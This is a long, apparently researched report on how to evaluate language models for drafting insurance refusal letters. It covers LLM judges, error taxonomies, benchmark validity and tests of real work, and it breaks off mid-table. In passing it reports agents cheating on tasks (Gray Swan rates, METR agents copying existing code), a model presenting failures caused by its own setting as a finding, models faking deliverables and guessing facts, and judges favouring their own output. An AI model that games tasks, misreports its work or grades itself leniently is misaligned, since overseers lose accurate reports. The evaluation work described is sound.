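Researchers disagree about how much of judges' self-preference is true favoritism. *Self- and Other-Labels Induce Bidirectional Bias in LLM Judges* (2026) cites Roytburg and colleagues, who attribute about 90% of measured self-preference to judges' uncertainty on hard questions. *Are LLM Evaluators Really Narcissists?* (2026) proposes a stricter test that compares how often a judge prefers its own wrong answer with how often it prefers a similarly wrong answer from an equally capable model.

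Uncertainty alone probably can't explain the results from Ansari and colleagues. If a strong model were guessing at random, it would rank its own answers closer to the middle of the list. But Claude Opus 5, whose answers the panel ranked best on average, ranked its own answers about one place higher than the other judges did. A simpler explanation is that a model writes what it would reward. If it treats a patient's allergies as a minor detail, it may leave them out of a note and then give the note full marks. Physicians had not finished reviewing the answers, so some models may also have been right about their own work and the other judges wrong.

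Self-preference may be weaker when the judge answers a factual question and is given the evidence. Ghafouri found no tendency for the judge to favor runs by its own model family after accounting for error type. In *Do LLM Recommenders Know When They're Hallucinating?*, the judge undercounted by nearly the same amount for a model from its own vendor (4.1 points) as for the others (3.9 points).

Using a judge from another developer is a simple precaution but may not be enough. *Who Judges Matters* (2026) cites research in which judges favored models from their own family and models that behave like them. Different judges also tend to miss the same errors. Ghafouri scored judges on how much more often they flagged a faulty run than its correct original. The best single judge scored 0.81, and combining all six raised this only to about 0.85. Misreported values were the hardest to catch. The judges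 caught 49% of them on average, and a majority vote caught only 35%.

Direct evidence on whether a judge shares the blind spots of the model it grades is harder to find. Ghafouri cites Fox and colleagues' finding that judges of AI clinical notes detect added or altered content but do little better than chance at detecting missing content. If the assistant doesn't mention the appeal form, the judge may well overlook the omission too.

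### Sorting errors automatically

A language model can also help build the categories, a job the insurer's claims expert did by hand. *ErrorMap and ErrorAtlas* (Ashury-Tahan, Mai and colleagues, 2026) describes a procedure for this, called ErrorMap, and a general taxonomy built with it, called ErrorAtlas.

ErrorMap starts with answers known to be wrong. An analyst model receives the question, the wrong answer, the reference answer if there is one, and up to three correct answers from other models. It lists what a correct answer needs, checks the wrong answer against each point, and writes a short label for the first major error. In one example, the question was what the Parkinson's drug Tasmar contains. The tested model named the active ingredient and described what the drug does, but left out the 13 inactive ingredients in the reference answer. The analyst model labeled this "Omission of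 Required Ingredient List".

The model then reads the labels in batches, proposes categories with definitions, and revises them as it sees more batches. Once the categories are final, it assigns every label to one of them. It can repeat the process inside each category to create further layers. For example, "Missing Historical Basis" falls under "Background Context Omission", which is part of "Missing Contextual Details", itself part of "Missing Required Element".

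ErrorAtlas has 17 top-level categories, based on a sample of about 7,000 errors that 83 models made on 35 sets of test tasks. According to the paper's percentages, the most common category was missing required elements (15.6%), followed by misread specifications (11.5%) and reasoning errors (9.1%), although its main list puts logical reasoning errors first. The mix of errors varied by model. On one group of tests, Gemini 2.0 Flash Lite left out content more often than the other models shown but made the fewest formatting errors, while Claude 3.5 Haiku was more prone to reasoning errors. All of these models are now old.

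The validation figures are less convincing than they look. A second language model approved about 91% of the individual analyses. It also chose the assigned category over a randomly selected one in 92% of cases, but guessing would have scored 50%. When the researchers reworded the analyst's prompt and compared 100 pairs of labels themselves, 25 pairs described different errors. The broad categories were more stable. A new run with a larger sample and a reworded prompt reproduced 88% of them, but a run with a smaller sample and a smaller model reproduced only 52%.

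Nogueira, Vieira and Campos (2026), in *Unreliable in Practice?*, checked their automated error sorting against experts' labels. They studied 86,726 programs, written by seven models, that either failed to compile (could not be translated into runnable form) or crashed when run. They adapted their error categories from an earlier manual study instead of having a model invent them. Two experts labeled 300 compilation errors and 300 crashes, and the researchers tested candidate classifiers on those labels. They chose GPT-4.1-mini, which matched the experts' labels exactly for 84% to 91% of compilation errors and 81% to 91% of crashes, depending on the programming language.

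These figures may slightly overstate the classifier's accuracy, because the researchers chose it using the same 600 examples on which they measured it. GPT-4.1-mini had also written some of the faulty programs. For crashes, the experts agreed with a kappa of only about 0.62 before they discussed their differences.

The classifier was weakest on "Other", the category for errors that fit nowhere else. Among compilation errors in Rust, it recognized only one of the four that the experts had put there. This undermines the paper's argument that the categories cover nearly everything because few errors land in "Other". A classifier that puts unfamiliar errors into familiar categories makes a taxonomy look more complete than it is. The classifier put 2.6% of Rust compilation errors in "Other", while the experts' sample suggests about 5% (4 of 75), though four examples are too few to settle the matter.

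The study still found differences between models too large for these mistakes to explain. Forgetting to import a code library caused 93% of Gemini 2.0 Flash's compilation errors in C++, but only one of the 102 made by the newer gpt-oss-120b. An automatic import check could fix most of these errors for a company using Gemini 2.0 Flash, but almost none for a company using gpt-oss-120b.

### What to automate

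The usual argument for judges is that human review doesn't scale. This argument is much stronger for stopping individual faulty letters before they go out than for estimating the rate of a common failure. A few hundred random letters are enough to estimate the rate, however many the insurer sends, but reading all 8,000 to catch the faulty ones would take more than 1,300 hours a month. In the deadline example, the judge flags 490 letters, which a handler could read in about 82 hours. Of these, 96 have wrong deadlines, compared with about seven in a random 490. A judge can therefore be a good screen even if most of its alarms are false, although this one would miss 24 faulty letters.

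The main argument against relying on judges is that they count only the errors they are told to look for. A judge that checks deadlines will pass a letter that wrongly tells a family their burned-down house is uninsured. Telling judges to look for any error helps somewhat. In Ghafouri's test, fixed rules missed all 60 wrong medical codes because no rule covered them, while judges given this general instruction caught 95%. But the same judges missed half of the misreported values. ErrorMap can create new error categories, but somebody first has to know which outputs are wrong.

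Fixed rules are still worth using where they apply. In Ghafouri's test, the rules caught 71% of the planted errors, a majority of the judges caught 87%, and the two together caught 97%. If the insurer keeps its amendments in a database, a short program can check each deadline against the correct one more reliably than a judge can.

To find failures that nobody has thought of, the insurer still needs people to read a random sample of letters, including ones the judge passed. It already needs such a sample to calibrate the judge, so one reading can serve both purposes. The experts should write down everything that looks wrong in each letter before they answer the question the judge was given.

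## Benchmark scores and other tests: statistical studies

An insurer choosing a model can look up benchmark scores long before it has any letters to review. If those scores predicted how well each model would do on the insurer's letters, it could review far fewer of them. A test's predictive validity is how well its scores forecast performance on another task. Most studies of it use scores on some tests to predict scores on others, because few researchers have access to companies' real work.

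### Order, level and error profile

A benchmark score might predict which of two models will do better on the insurer's letters (the order), what share of the letters each will get right (the level), or which mistakes each will make (the error profile). A score can predict the order and the level perfectly without predicting the error profile.

Suppose a benchmark has 1,000 questions, 200 of them about dates. Model A misses 100 of the date questions and nothing else, while model B misses 10% of every kind of question. Both score 90%. How often each model fails at the insurer depends on the insurer's own mix of work:

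error rate = (share of date tasks × error rate on dates) + (share of other tasks × error rate on other tasks)

| Share of date tasks | Model A's error rate | Model B's error rate |
|---|---|---|
| 5% | 2.5% | 10% |
| 20% (same as the benchmark) | 10% | 10% |
| 60% | 30% | 10% |

In the middle row, the benchmark scores predict both the tie and the 10% error rate exactly. But in 1,000 tasks, model A would get 100 dates wrong and model B 20. If a wrong date can make a customer lose the right to appeal, model B is probably the safer choice, but the insurer could not learn this from the two scores.

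Any single score is consistent with a wide range of error rates in deployment. A model that scores 90% on this benchmark could fail between none and half of the date questions, so its error rate in a deployment with 60% date tasks could be from 5% to 30%.

A separate score for date questions would help, because the insurer could then weight the error rate for each type of question by how often that type comes up in its work. It would still have to assume that the benchmark's date questions resemble its own. The benchmark's questions may require only counting days, while the insurer's wrong deadlines occur because the software never retrieves the policy amendment.

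Benchmark scores also give little information about how severe a model's errors are. *Flaws in the LLM Automation Narrative* (2026) criticizes tests that mark every answer as right or wrong, because they count a coding agent's misspelled command and its deletion of a company's live database as one error each, even though the deletion does far more damage.

### New questions of the same kind

The best-known evidence that programs can keep their ranking on a new test even when their scores fall comes from image recognition. In 2019, Recht and colleagues built new test sets for ImageNet and CIFAR-10, two collections of labeled pictures that researchers had long used to compare programs. On the new ImageNet pictures, the programs' accuracy fell by 11 to 14 percentage points, but their ranking stayed almost the same.

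In *Compass and certificate*, Koyejo uses this result to explain why people disagree about benchmarks. Researchers mostly use a benchmark as a compass, to find out whether one model is better than another. Critics object to using it as a certificate that a model is good enough for a particular job. A benchmark can be useful for comparing models even if it is useless as a certificate. An insurer might reasonably use published scores to pick three models to try, but a 90% score is no reason to expect a model to get 90% of the insurer's letters right.

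Even this result may not carry over to an organization's own tasks. The new pictures were a fresh and somewhat harder sample of the same task, while drafting refusal letters differs from a science quiz much more than one set of photographs differs from another. Koyejo also warns that the result may not hold if some developers train their models for a particular test more than others do.

### Predicting one benchmark from others

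Language models that do well on one benchmark tend to do well on others. Zeng and Papailiopoulos (2026), in *You Don't Need to Run Every Eval*, collected 2,604 published scores of 84 models on 133 benchmarks. They hid some scores and predicted them from the rest. The best method summarized each model with two numbers, and half of its predictions were within 4.6 points of the true score. It put 92.1% of pairs of models in the right order, with a tolerance of five points.

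That is impressive for scores collected from many sources, since changing only the software that runs a test can shift a score by more than five points. But Zeng and Papailiopoulos point out that running a benchmark can still show where a model fails, which a predicted score can't.

*One Capability or Many?* (Zhu, 2026) tested whether general scores predict performance on benchmarks meant to resemble paid work. The study used scores on 12 benchmarks from 96 versions of recent models, including the same model at different effort settings. Four of the benchmarks were "economic" ones that imitate professional tasks or the use of software tools. Zhu predicted scores on each economic benchmark from scores on the other 11 benchmarks.

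| Information used for the prediction | Variation in economic scores explained |
|---|---|
| Release date and scale | 46% |
| Average of the other 11 scores | 77% |
| Three statistical factors drawn from the other 11 scores | 81% |

The small advantage of three factors over a simple average disappeared when Zhu used prediction methods based on decision trees, though these methods fitted the data less well.

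The 77% describes differences among all 96 versions, from weak to strong, and the typical prediction error was still nearly half of the standard deviation among them. The figure is less useful to a buyer, who usually has a shortlist of strong models with similar averages, because the unexplained part may be most of what separates those models. Newer models also tend to score higher on everything, so a ranking of models released months apart largely reflects their release dates, and Zhu therefore recommends comparing models released at about the same time.

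Krumdick, Wiemerslage and colleagues (2026), in *Cost-Efficient Estimation of General Abilities Across Benchmarks*, needed only a few answers from a new model to predict its scores on many tasks. They used item response theory, which psychologists developed for human exams. Its basic formula is

chance of a correct answer = 1 ÷ (1 + e^(−a(θ − d)))

where θ is the model's ability, d is the question's difficulty, and a is how sharply the question separates strong models from weak ones. If a is 1, a model whose ability equals the difficulty has a 50% chance of answering correctly, and one whose ability is two units higher has an 88% chance. Krumdick and colleagues extended the formula to give each model a general ability and several more specific ones.

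In one study, researchers tested 65 models on 109,564 questions from 163 tasks. In each trial, they estimated the difficulty of the questions from the answers of 55 models, then tried to predict the scores of the other 10. For each of those 10, software repeatedly chose the next question whose answer would improve the predictions most. After 16 questions, it could predict a model's average score on each of 112 other tasks with a mean error of less than seven points. The main analysis left out reasoning models, which work through a problem at length before answering, but a preliminary check suggested that the method works for them too.

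An insurer would have trouble using any of these three methods, because they all require other models' results on the task being predicted. Krumdick and colleagues had results from 55 other models on the 112 tasks that were new to the 10 models, but nobody has run 55 models on the insurer's letters. A vendor with many clients might have results from several models on similar work, but probably from far fewer than 55.

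The predictions are also too coarse for individual failure modes. The insurer's wrong deadlines affect 1.5% of refusal letters, and a prediction that can easily be off by five or seven points won't reveal whether a new model would cut that to zero or double it.

### Predicting success on individual tasks

A method called ADeLe rates what each task requires, so it doesn't need other models' results. *General Scales Unlock AI Evaluation with Explanatory and Predictive Power* (Zhou, Pacchiardi and colleagues, 2025) presents 18 scales for demands such as logical reasoning, knowledge of the natural sciences and picking out relevant information. Each scale runs from 0 (not required) to 5 or more. GPT-4o rated 16,108 questions from 20 benchmarks on all 18 scales, and its ratings agreed well with those of a small group of people.

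The researchers then gave the questions to 15 models. They define a model's ability on a scale as the level of demand at which it succeeds half the time. Measuring ability this way can explain scores that seem to contradict each other. *General scales unlock AI evaluation with explanatory and predictive power* (2026), the version published in *Nature*, reports that one DeepSeek model scored 90.5%, 61.8%, 59.1% and 13.3% on four benchmarks meant to test mathematical reasoning. The model's ability in quantitative reasoning was 4.5. The typical question on the easiest benchmark had a demand of 2, while questions on the hardest had demands of around 4 or 5 on several scales. An insurer that knew only the 90.5% score might have greatly overestimated how well the model would do on harder problems.

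To predict whether a model would answer a given question correctly, Zhou and colleagues trained a separate statistical program for each model on the demand ratings and the model's past successes and failures. They measured each program's accuracy by its AUROC, the chance that it gives a higher probability of success to a random question the model will get right than to a random question it will get wrong. Guessing scores 0.5, and perfect prediction scores 1.

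| Questions to be predicted | AUROC |
|---|---|
| New questions from familiar tasks | 0.84 |
| Questions from unfamiliar tasks | 0.81 |
| Questions from unfamiliar benchmarks | 0.75 |
| Any of these, using only the model's average score | 0.50 |

An average score does no better than guessing here because it gives every question the same chance of success. For the insurer, the most relevant figure is 0.75, since its letters would be unfamiliar to the program. At that level, if the program compared a letter that fails with one that succeeds, it would rank the failing letter as safer about a quarter of the time. That might still be accurate enough for choosing which drafts a handler should read first.

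Buyers may see a higher figure in Microsoft's *ADeLe*, a summary for general readers, which reports about 88% accuracy on new tasks for models such as GPT-4o. This appears to be GPT-4o's AUROC of 0.88 on familiar tasks, and AUROC is not the share of predictions that were correct. GPT-4o's AUROC on unfamiliar tasks is 0.85.

ADeLe comes closer to an error profile than any average score does, because it can indicate which kinds of task a model will probably fail. But it predicts only whether an answer will be wrong, not what the error will be, such as an invented phone call or an outdated deadline in a letter. It also tests models on self-contained questions, whereas the insurer's application has to find the right documents first. No estimate of the model's reasoning ability will reveal that the software never searches for amendments.

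### When benchmark scores do not transfer

Gevers and Daelemans (2026), in *Benchmarking the Benchmarks*, found that benchmark scores predicted other results much less well. They tested 23 models on four popular benchmarks of common sense, such as WinoGrande, which tests whether a model can tell what an ambiguous word refers to. They also tested the models on a version of each benchmark with some questions removed or reworded to fix known flaws. The researchers then tried to use these scores to predict scores on eight other tasks that seem to need common sense, such as recognizing sarcasm or working out what a character with a false belief will do.

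The researchers built their predictions from five families of models and tested them on the sixth. They measured the results with R², which is 1 for perfect prediction, 0 for doing no better than always guessing the average, and negative for doing worse. For accuracy scores, the best predictions using commonsense benchmarks reached an R² of 0.48 for false beliefs, 0.45 for TRIP (a task about whether everyday events are physically plausible), and 0.24 for recognizing what a sentence presupposes. R² was negative for sarcasm and for CEI, a test of social understanding. On one task, inferring what a speaker implies, models with higher benchmark scores tended to do worse by one of the two measures.

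Picking a model by its benchmark rank would often have been a mistake. The 23 models moved by six places in rank on average between a benchmark and one of the other tasks. If the order on the second task had been random, they would have moved by about 7.7 places on average.

The repaired benchmarks predicted no better than the originals. Most of them ranked the models in much the same order, so they added little information. Rewording WinoGrande did change the order, but it lowered the benchmark's correlation with the false-belief task from 0.88 to 0.35. Fixing bad questions is still worthwhile, but a buyer shouldn't assume that a cleaner test predicts performance on other work better.

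These results may not generalize far. The models were small or medium-sized and came from older families, such as OPT and Pythia. Every task was multiple choice, and the researchers scored the probability that a model gave to each option instead of having it write an answer. Some tasks had very few questions. CEI had only 31, so a model with a true accuracy of 50% could easily score anywhere from about 32% to 68%. No benchmark can predict differences that are mostly noise, so some of the apparent failures to transfer may have occurred because the tasks had too few questions to measure accuracy precisely.

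Many of the benchmarks in the more optimistic studies resemble each other, with short questions about mathematics, science or code and answers that software can check. A model that does well on 100 such tests will probably do well on another, but writing a refusal letter based on three documents may have less in common with those tests than they have with each other. Models that differ enormously in size are also easy to rank, but a buyer rarely needs help choosing between the best model and a tiny one. The evidence is therefore strongest for rough comparisons across standard tests, and much weaker for a close choice between two good models on unusual work.

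### Does the test measure what its name claims?

An insurer might ignore the general average and look for a benchmark with a name like "legal reasoning". This helps if the benchmark has construct validity, meaning that it measures what it claims to measure. Zhu cites a 2025 review of 445 benchmarks in which only 53.4% offered any evidence of construct validity, and only 16% reported uncertainty estimates or statistical tests when comparing models.

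Zhou and colleagues found that benchmarks often require abilities that their names don't indicate. A benchmark based on civil service exams is supposed to measure logical reasoning, but its questions also require considerable ability in most of the other areas the researchers rated, so a model could fail them for reasons unrelated to logic. The questions in three benchmarks about time covered only a narrow range of difficulty in reasoning about time. An insurer worried about deadlines might choose these benchmarks and learn little about how a model handles harder questions about dates.

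Kearns (2025) argues in *Quantifying construct validity in large language model evaluations* that the "capabilities" researchers extract from benchmark scores are often just proxies for model size. Large models do better on nearly everything, so two tests can correlate strongly even if they measure different skills. According to Zhu, the average correlation between tests fell from 0.64 to 0.48 when Kearns adjusted the scores for size.

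Zhu tested whether the four economic benchmarks measure something distinct from the others. They did not form a separate factor under the rule Zhu had set in advance, so a high score for "economic" tasks may mostly repeat what the general average already shows. The four may still add some information that the others lack, so Zhu doesn't conclude that they are worthless. Testing that properly would require predicting scores on the four without using any of them, or comparing those scores with results from outside the leaderboard.

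Philosophers disagree about what would make a test valid in the first place. Freiesleben (2026), in *Establishing Construct Validity in LLM Capability Benchmarks Requires Nomological Networks*, compares three accounts:

- On the causal account, an ability such as reasoning has to exist inside the model, and differences in that ability have to cause the differences in scores.
- On the inferential account, a test is valid for a particular use if evidence supports the conclusions that people draw from its scores.
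- On the nomological account, an ability gets its meaning from its expected relationships with tasks and other abilities. A reasoning test is valid if its scores show those relationships.

Freiesleben prefers the nomological account because the causal account requires claims about what exists inside a language model that researchers can't yet support, and the inferential account doesn't explain what "reasoning" means. On the nomological account, researchers should set out how reasoning relates to things like memory and solving logic puzzles before they write a benchmark for it. Freiesleben suggests starting with theories of human abilities, but accepts that a model's abilities may be related in different ways.

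Gevers and Daelemans tested whether benchmarks better predict performance on tasks from their own area. If a benchmark of social common sense measures a distinct social ability, it should predict performance on social tasks better than a benchmark about physical objects does. Overall, scores on benchmarks and tasks from matching areas were more weakly correlated than scores on those from different areas. The benchmarks' names were therefore a poor guide to what their scores would predict, at least for these models.

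The inferential account is probably the most useful for the insurer, which needs to know whether a particular score justifies letting a model draft refusal letters and doesn't need to settle what reasoning is. Evidence that the score justifies this would have to include some refusal letters.

### Do different models make the same mistakes?

Studies of correlated errors offer some evidence of how much of an error inventory still applies after an insurer changes models, although most of these studies use multiple-choice questions.

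*Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (Kim, Garg and colleagues, 2025) reports how often two models chose the same wrong option on questions they both answered incorrectly.

| Leaderboard | Models | Questions | Same wrong answer | Expected from random choice |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Helm | 71 | 14,042 | 60% | 33% |
| Hugging Face | 349 | 12,032 | 42% | 13% |

Models from the same company or with the same underlying design agreed more often. More accurate models also shared more of their mistakes, even across companies. An insurer that switches from one leading model to another may therefore see many of the same errors.

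Random choice is an easy baseline to exceed, though, because people who write multiple-choice questions usually include a tempting wrong answer. Two students who both missed a question would probably also pick the same wrong answer more often than chance.

Kim and colleagues also had 20 models rate how well résumés matched job descriptions, which is closer to real work. They compared the models' ratings with their own and found that the models' errors were strongly correlated, with a correlation of about 0.65 between two typical models from different companies. But this figure may be too high, because when a human rating is odd, every model that disagrees with it seems to make the same error.

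Models' errors were also correlated in a forecasting study, *The Oracle's Fingerprint* (2026). The errors of GPT-4o, Claude and Gemini on 568 questions had an average correlation of 0.77. For human forecasters, the paper cites a typical range of 0.1 to 0.3 from earlier research.

Sharing a wrong answer is not the same as failing on the same questions. *Do Large Language Models Know Colombian Law?* (2026) found that models that missed a question chose the same wrong option 87% of the time. A majority vote of 15 models got 84.3% of the questions right, which was worse than the best single model's 90.5%. Yet at least one model gave the correct answer to 98.4% of the questions. If the best model was among the 15, some other model correctly answered at least 83% of the questions that the best one missed:

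(98.4 − 90.5) ÷ (100 − 90.5) ≈ 0.83

Some of those correct answers may have been lucky guesses. Still, the models don't always seem to miss the same questions, but when they do, they seem to give the same wrong answers. A description of a failure mode may therefore apply to a new model even when the failure rate doesn't.

Failure rates can differ greatly between models. In Nogueira and colleagues' study, for example, missing imports were the main C++ compilation error for one model and almost absent for another. New failures can also appear, as they did with newer versions of ChatGPT in the Stanford exercise. Problems that start outside the model, such as policy amendments that the software never retrieves, will probably remain. After switching models, the insurer should use its existing list of failure modes to decide what to check first, but treat every rate as unknown until it has reviewed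 a new sample.

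## Benchmark scores and real work: direct comparisons

A few groups have tested models on work that people are normally paid to do, and many of those models also have general benchmark scores. Few of the tasks resemble refusal letters, but they are more relevant to the insurer's question than another multiple-choice test would be.

### Epoch AI's own work

Epoch AI, a research group that tracks AI progress, publishes the Epoch Capabilities Index, which combines many benchmarks into one score. In October 2026 it also reported a test of how well models did its own staff's work (Mantell and Stewart, 2026, in *The Epoch Brief*). Six models attempted 11 tasks in five areas: graphic design, short research reports, interactive data tools, research on AI data centers, and research design. Each model had its own workspace and Google account, and received about as much background as a new employee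 would. It had one attempt at each task and no human help.

Epoch staff wrote a rubric for the work and graded the submissions by hand, using the standards they apply to each other. *We tried to automate Epoch* (Hong, Burnham and Bye, 2026) explains that a score of 65% means the output met 65% of the rubric's items, and that automating the task would be fine only at 100%. Epoch would have rejected or sent back every submission if an employee had handed it in.

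*How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?* (Hong, 2026) reports that a second round followed in November. The index score of 174 comes from *The Epoch Brief* (Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart, 2026).

| Model | Epoch's index | Epoch's own tasks |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra (October) | 169 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 (October) | 166 | 65% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra (November) | about 174 | 65% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 (November) | 174 | 82% |

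In October, the leading models from OpenAI and Anthropic were three points apart on the index and tied on Epoch's work tasks. By November, OpenAI's model had gained about five points on the index with no visible gain on the tasks, while Anthropic's had gained eight points and improved a lot on the tasks. The two were then roughly tied on the index, but Anthropic's model led by 17 points on the tasks. An organization could not have used the index scores to tell which November model was better at this work.

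The 17-point gap is uncertain too, because it comes from only 11 tasks. If the difference between the two models varied from task to task with a standard deviation of 25 points, the 95% margin on the average difference would be about 17 points, so the true gap could be anywhere from close to zero to twice as large. Epoch's staff also do an unusual kind of work, and another group's graders might have cared less about the flaws that Epoch's graders marked down.

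The descriptions of what went wrong are probably more useful than the averages. In one October task, GPT-6 Astra had to run a pilot experiment on other models. It set their token budget (the limit on how much text a model may produce) too low, so 22% of the runs returned no answer. It then presented the missing answers as a key finding about what those models could do. At the insurer, a similar mistake might be reporting that a fifth of customers gave no reason for their claim, when in fact the software had failed to open their forms.

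Fable 5.1 had a milder problem: despite having plenty of examples of Epoch's style, it produced a chart so crowded that it communicated little, while an Epoch designer made a simple one. If each rubric item counts equally, a model could lose as many points for the crowded chart as for the false finding.

In November, no model met the employee standard on any task, although two Claude models analyzed a data center at the level Epoch expects of a contractor. On research tasks, the models reused existing ideas, stuck with their first attempts and had trouble picking out the key findings. They also preferred their own output to better work by people.

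Epoch removed the task of making a basic chart from its test because Fable 5.1 usually produces an acceptable one in one try. Staff now partly automate that step. Removing tasks that models can do keeps the test hard, but it also makes the average score a poor estimate of how much of Epoch's work models can do. Adding one task with a perfect score would raise an average of 65% over 11 tasks to about 68%.

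### The Remote Labor Index

The Remote Labor Index is a much larger test, with 240 projects that clients had already paid freelancers to complete. Human judges compare an agent's work with the freelancer's and decide whether a reasonable client would find it at least as good. Scale AI, which built the test with the Center for AI Safety, reports that the best agent at the launch in October 2025 succeeded on six projects, or 2.5%. Those six were mostly cheap, worth $1,720 of the $143,991 that freelancers had earned for all 240, or 1.2%.

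| Date | Best agent or model | Projects completed acceptably |
|---|---|---|
| October 2025 | Manus | 2.5% |
| February 2026 | Claude Opus 4.6 | 4.2% |
| Mid-2026 | Claude Fable 5 | 15.8% |
| November 2026 | Claude Fable 5.2 | 41.3% |

Better models explain much of this rise, but the surrounding software improved as well. Brand and Burnham (2026) point out in *What do “economic value” benchmarks tell us?* that the first agents had one hour per project and little of the relevant software. By mid-2026, according to the Center for AI Safety's *A Significant Increase in Digital Labor Automation*, agents had 24 hours, a desktop with more than 30 professional programs, and a second agent that criticized each draft until it approved one or the budget ran out. The budget was $150 per project for Fable 5 and $50 for the other models, because Fable 5 costs more to run. A company that used the same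 model without the critic would probably get worse results.

The ranking has recently followed the general index, though this comparison covers only three models. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Fable 5.2 and Claude Mythos 5.2* (2026) gives 41.3% for Fable 5.2 and about 21% each for Claude Opus 5.5 and GPT-6 Astra. Their scores on Epoch's index are 174, 169 and 169, which is the same order, including the tie. The launch results can't add much because the models were only a few projects apart. In *AI still fails at completing real-life work tasks, study finds*, Jones (2025) puts the last-placed model at 0.8%, or two projects, and the winner at six projects.

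Even a perfect ranking would not have shown how often a model succeeds. In February 2026, Brand and Burnham compared three tests of paid work.

| Test | Typical work | Information supplied | Top score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Remote Labor Index | Animation, product design, video | Only what is needed | 4% |
| APEX-Agents | Banking, consulting, corporate law | Many irrelevant files too | 30% |
| GDPval | Research and writing in 44 occupations | Only what is needed | 74% |

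GPT-5.2 did at least as well as a professional on 71% of GDPval's tasks and on 2.5% of the Remote Labor Index's projects. In both tests, people compare the model's work with a professional's, so the difference comes mainly from the kind of work and the tools available. The insurer's letters look more like GDPval's tasks, but its claim files are probably as cluttered as the folders in APEX-Agents, where the best model scored only 30%.

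On the Remote Labor Index, models did no worse on projects that had taken people longer, so job length didn't help predict failures either. The Center for AI Safety says models could not transcribe music, which a skilled person does quickly, but finished some digital art in minutes that would take a person hours. An insurer therefore shouldn't assume that an assistant is safe to use for letters just because they are short.

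Scale AI also sorted the 2025 agents' failures by type. Of the failed submissions, 45.6% were below professional quality, 35.7% were incomplete or malformed, 17.6% had technical problems such as corrupt or empty files, and 14.8% were inconsistent between files. Some had more than one problem. These percentages are now out of date, since Fable 5.2 completes about 16 times as many projects as the best of those agents.

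By mid-2026 some failures were harder to see. When one project asked for a floor plan and realistic pictures of a redesigned bathroom, GPT-5.5 delivered a good-looking picture, but it had made the picture with an image generator, and the 3D model the picture was supposed to show was crude and misshapen. Mollick (2026) writes in *Fable 5.2 and Jagged AGI* that the newest model's weaknesses are no longer simple errors or hallucinations, which makes them harder to describe. This is one experienced user's impression of one model, and some rival models still often invent answers.

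### Choosing between the leaders

General benchmark scores have a good record of separating strong models from weak ones. The models with downloadable weights, which generally trail the leaders on benchmarks, struggled even with Epoch's well-defined tasks. As benchmark scores have risen, performance on real tasks has improved too. In February 2026, for Epoch AI's *How close is AI to taking my job*, a researcher there tried to hand some regular duties over to AI, and it failed at all of them. Eight months later, Epoch was partly automating its basic charts.

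GDPx, a benchmark from the research firm SemiAnalysis, supports the same view. Its 206 tasks, which the firm made with 14 specialist suppliers, cover 11 fields, including law, finance and chip design. On its launch day, November 1, 2026, the best model scored 12%. By the end of the month, GPT-6.2 Astra was first with 19.3% and Fable 5.2 was second with 16.4%, according to *Evaluating Recent Model Releases on GDPx* (Kan, Megalaa and colleagues, 2026). The same two models lead Epoch's index. The best model from any other company scored 10.9% on GDPx.

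But GDPx ranks the two leading models in the opposite order from Epoch's own tasks. The 2.9-point gap is well within the margin of error, which is about seven points if each task counts as pass or fail and the two scores are treated as independent. The two tests also cover different work. Kan and colleagues note that safety filters lowered both models' scores by blocking some tasks, mainly in biology, cybersecurity and AI alignment. Those blocks should count as failures for a biology laboratory, but an insurer can mostly ignore them.

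Scores for separate fields may help where the overall score does not. *GPT-6 Astra leads on math benchmarks, but not on software engineering* (Lee) splits an earlier version of Epoch's index by subject. GPT-6 Astra led Fable 5.1 overall by 166 to 164 and set a record of 170 in mathematics, but it trailed by 164 to 167 in software engineering. Its successor, GPT-6.2 Astra, leads GDPx overall, but Kan and colleagues still call it bad at software engineering. A software company that looked only at the overall scores would have missed this weakness, which seems to have lasted through an update.

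### Tests of a single failure

An organization that fears one particular error can look for a test of that error. For example, the independent testing firm Artificial Analysis tests for guessing with AA-Omniscience. Of the questions a model fails to answer correctly, the test measures the share on which it gave a wrong answer instead of declining to answer. The firm's *OpenAI has the #2 model in the Intelligence Index* (2026) gives the November figure for GPT-6.2 Astra, and its *Gemini 4 Carbon is the new #1* (2026) gives the October figures for other models.

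The security startup Gray Swan measures how often agents cheat on their tasks. Its *Frontier Hazard Tracker* (2026) covers 25 scenarios.

| Model | Epoch's index | Guesses when it doesn't know | Cheats on tasks |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6.2 Astra | about 174 | 59% | 0.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 174 | – | 4.1% |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 169 | 50% | – |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 166 | 4% | – |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 157 | – | 62.8% |

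Among these models, the ones with higher index scores guess more and cheat less. GPT-6.2 Astra has the lowest cheating rate in Gray Swan's results and the highest guessing rate in the table, so neither "honest" nor "dishonest" fully describes it. With three models in each column, the pattern could easily be a coincidence. Other models fit the pattern only partly. Gemini 4 Carbon guessed 11% of the time, and Grok 4.7 cheated in 50.9% of its runs.

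For an organization worried about invented facts, the difference between 59% and 4% is probably more informative than an eight-point difference on a general index. The guessing rate covers only the questions a model doesn't know the answer to, so a buyer also needs to know how many it does know to work out how often it will be wrong. For example, a model that knows 90% of the answers and guesses on 59% of the rest would give about six wrong answers per 100 questions. A model that knows only 40% and guesses on 11% of the rest would give about seven wrong answers and leave 53 questions unanswered.

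The test must also resemble the work. AA-Omniscience measures what a model does when it can't recall a fact, whereas the insurer's assistant should be taking its facts from the claim file. A model that guesses at obscure facts may or may not stick closely to a document it is given. The insurer could find out in a day or two by taking 50 old claim files, removing from each file one fact that the letter needs, such as the date of an engineer's visit, and counting how many drafts invent it. The result wouldn't show how often live letters contain invented facts, since most files are complete, but it would compare two models on the failure that the claims expert had already found.

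A cheating rate is more relevant to agents that can take shortcuts. In a 2025 coding test by METR, a nonprofit that evaluates AI models, some agents searched the web and found the code a person had already written for the same task. An assistant that can only draft letters has fewer chances to cheat. The insurer should look at the cheating results again if it later lets the assistant close claims.

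### Good answers alone, poor answers in use

Benchmark results fail to carry over partly because the people using a model don't write like benchmark authors. *Reliability of LLMs as medical assistants for the general public* (Bean, Payne and colleagues, 2026) reports a randomized trial with 1,298 people in the United Kingdom. Participants read medical scenarios, then named conditions that might be responsible and chose what kind of care to seek, from looking after themselves to calling an ambulance. Some used one of three models (GPT-4o, Llama 3 or Command R+), while a control group used whatever they would normally use at home, such as a search engine.

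| | Named a relevant condition | Chose the right level of care |
|---|---|---|
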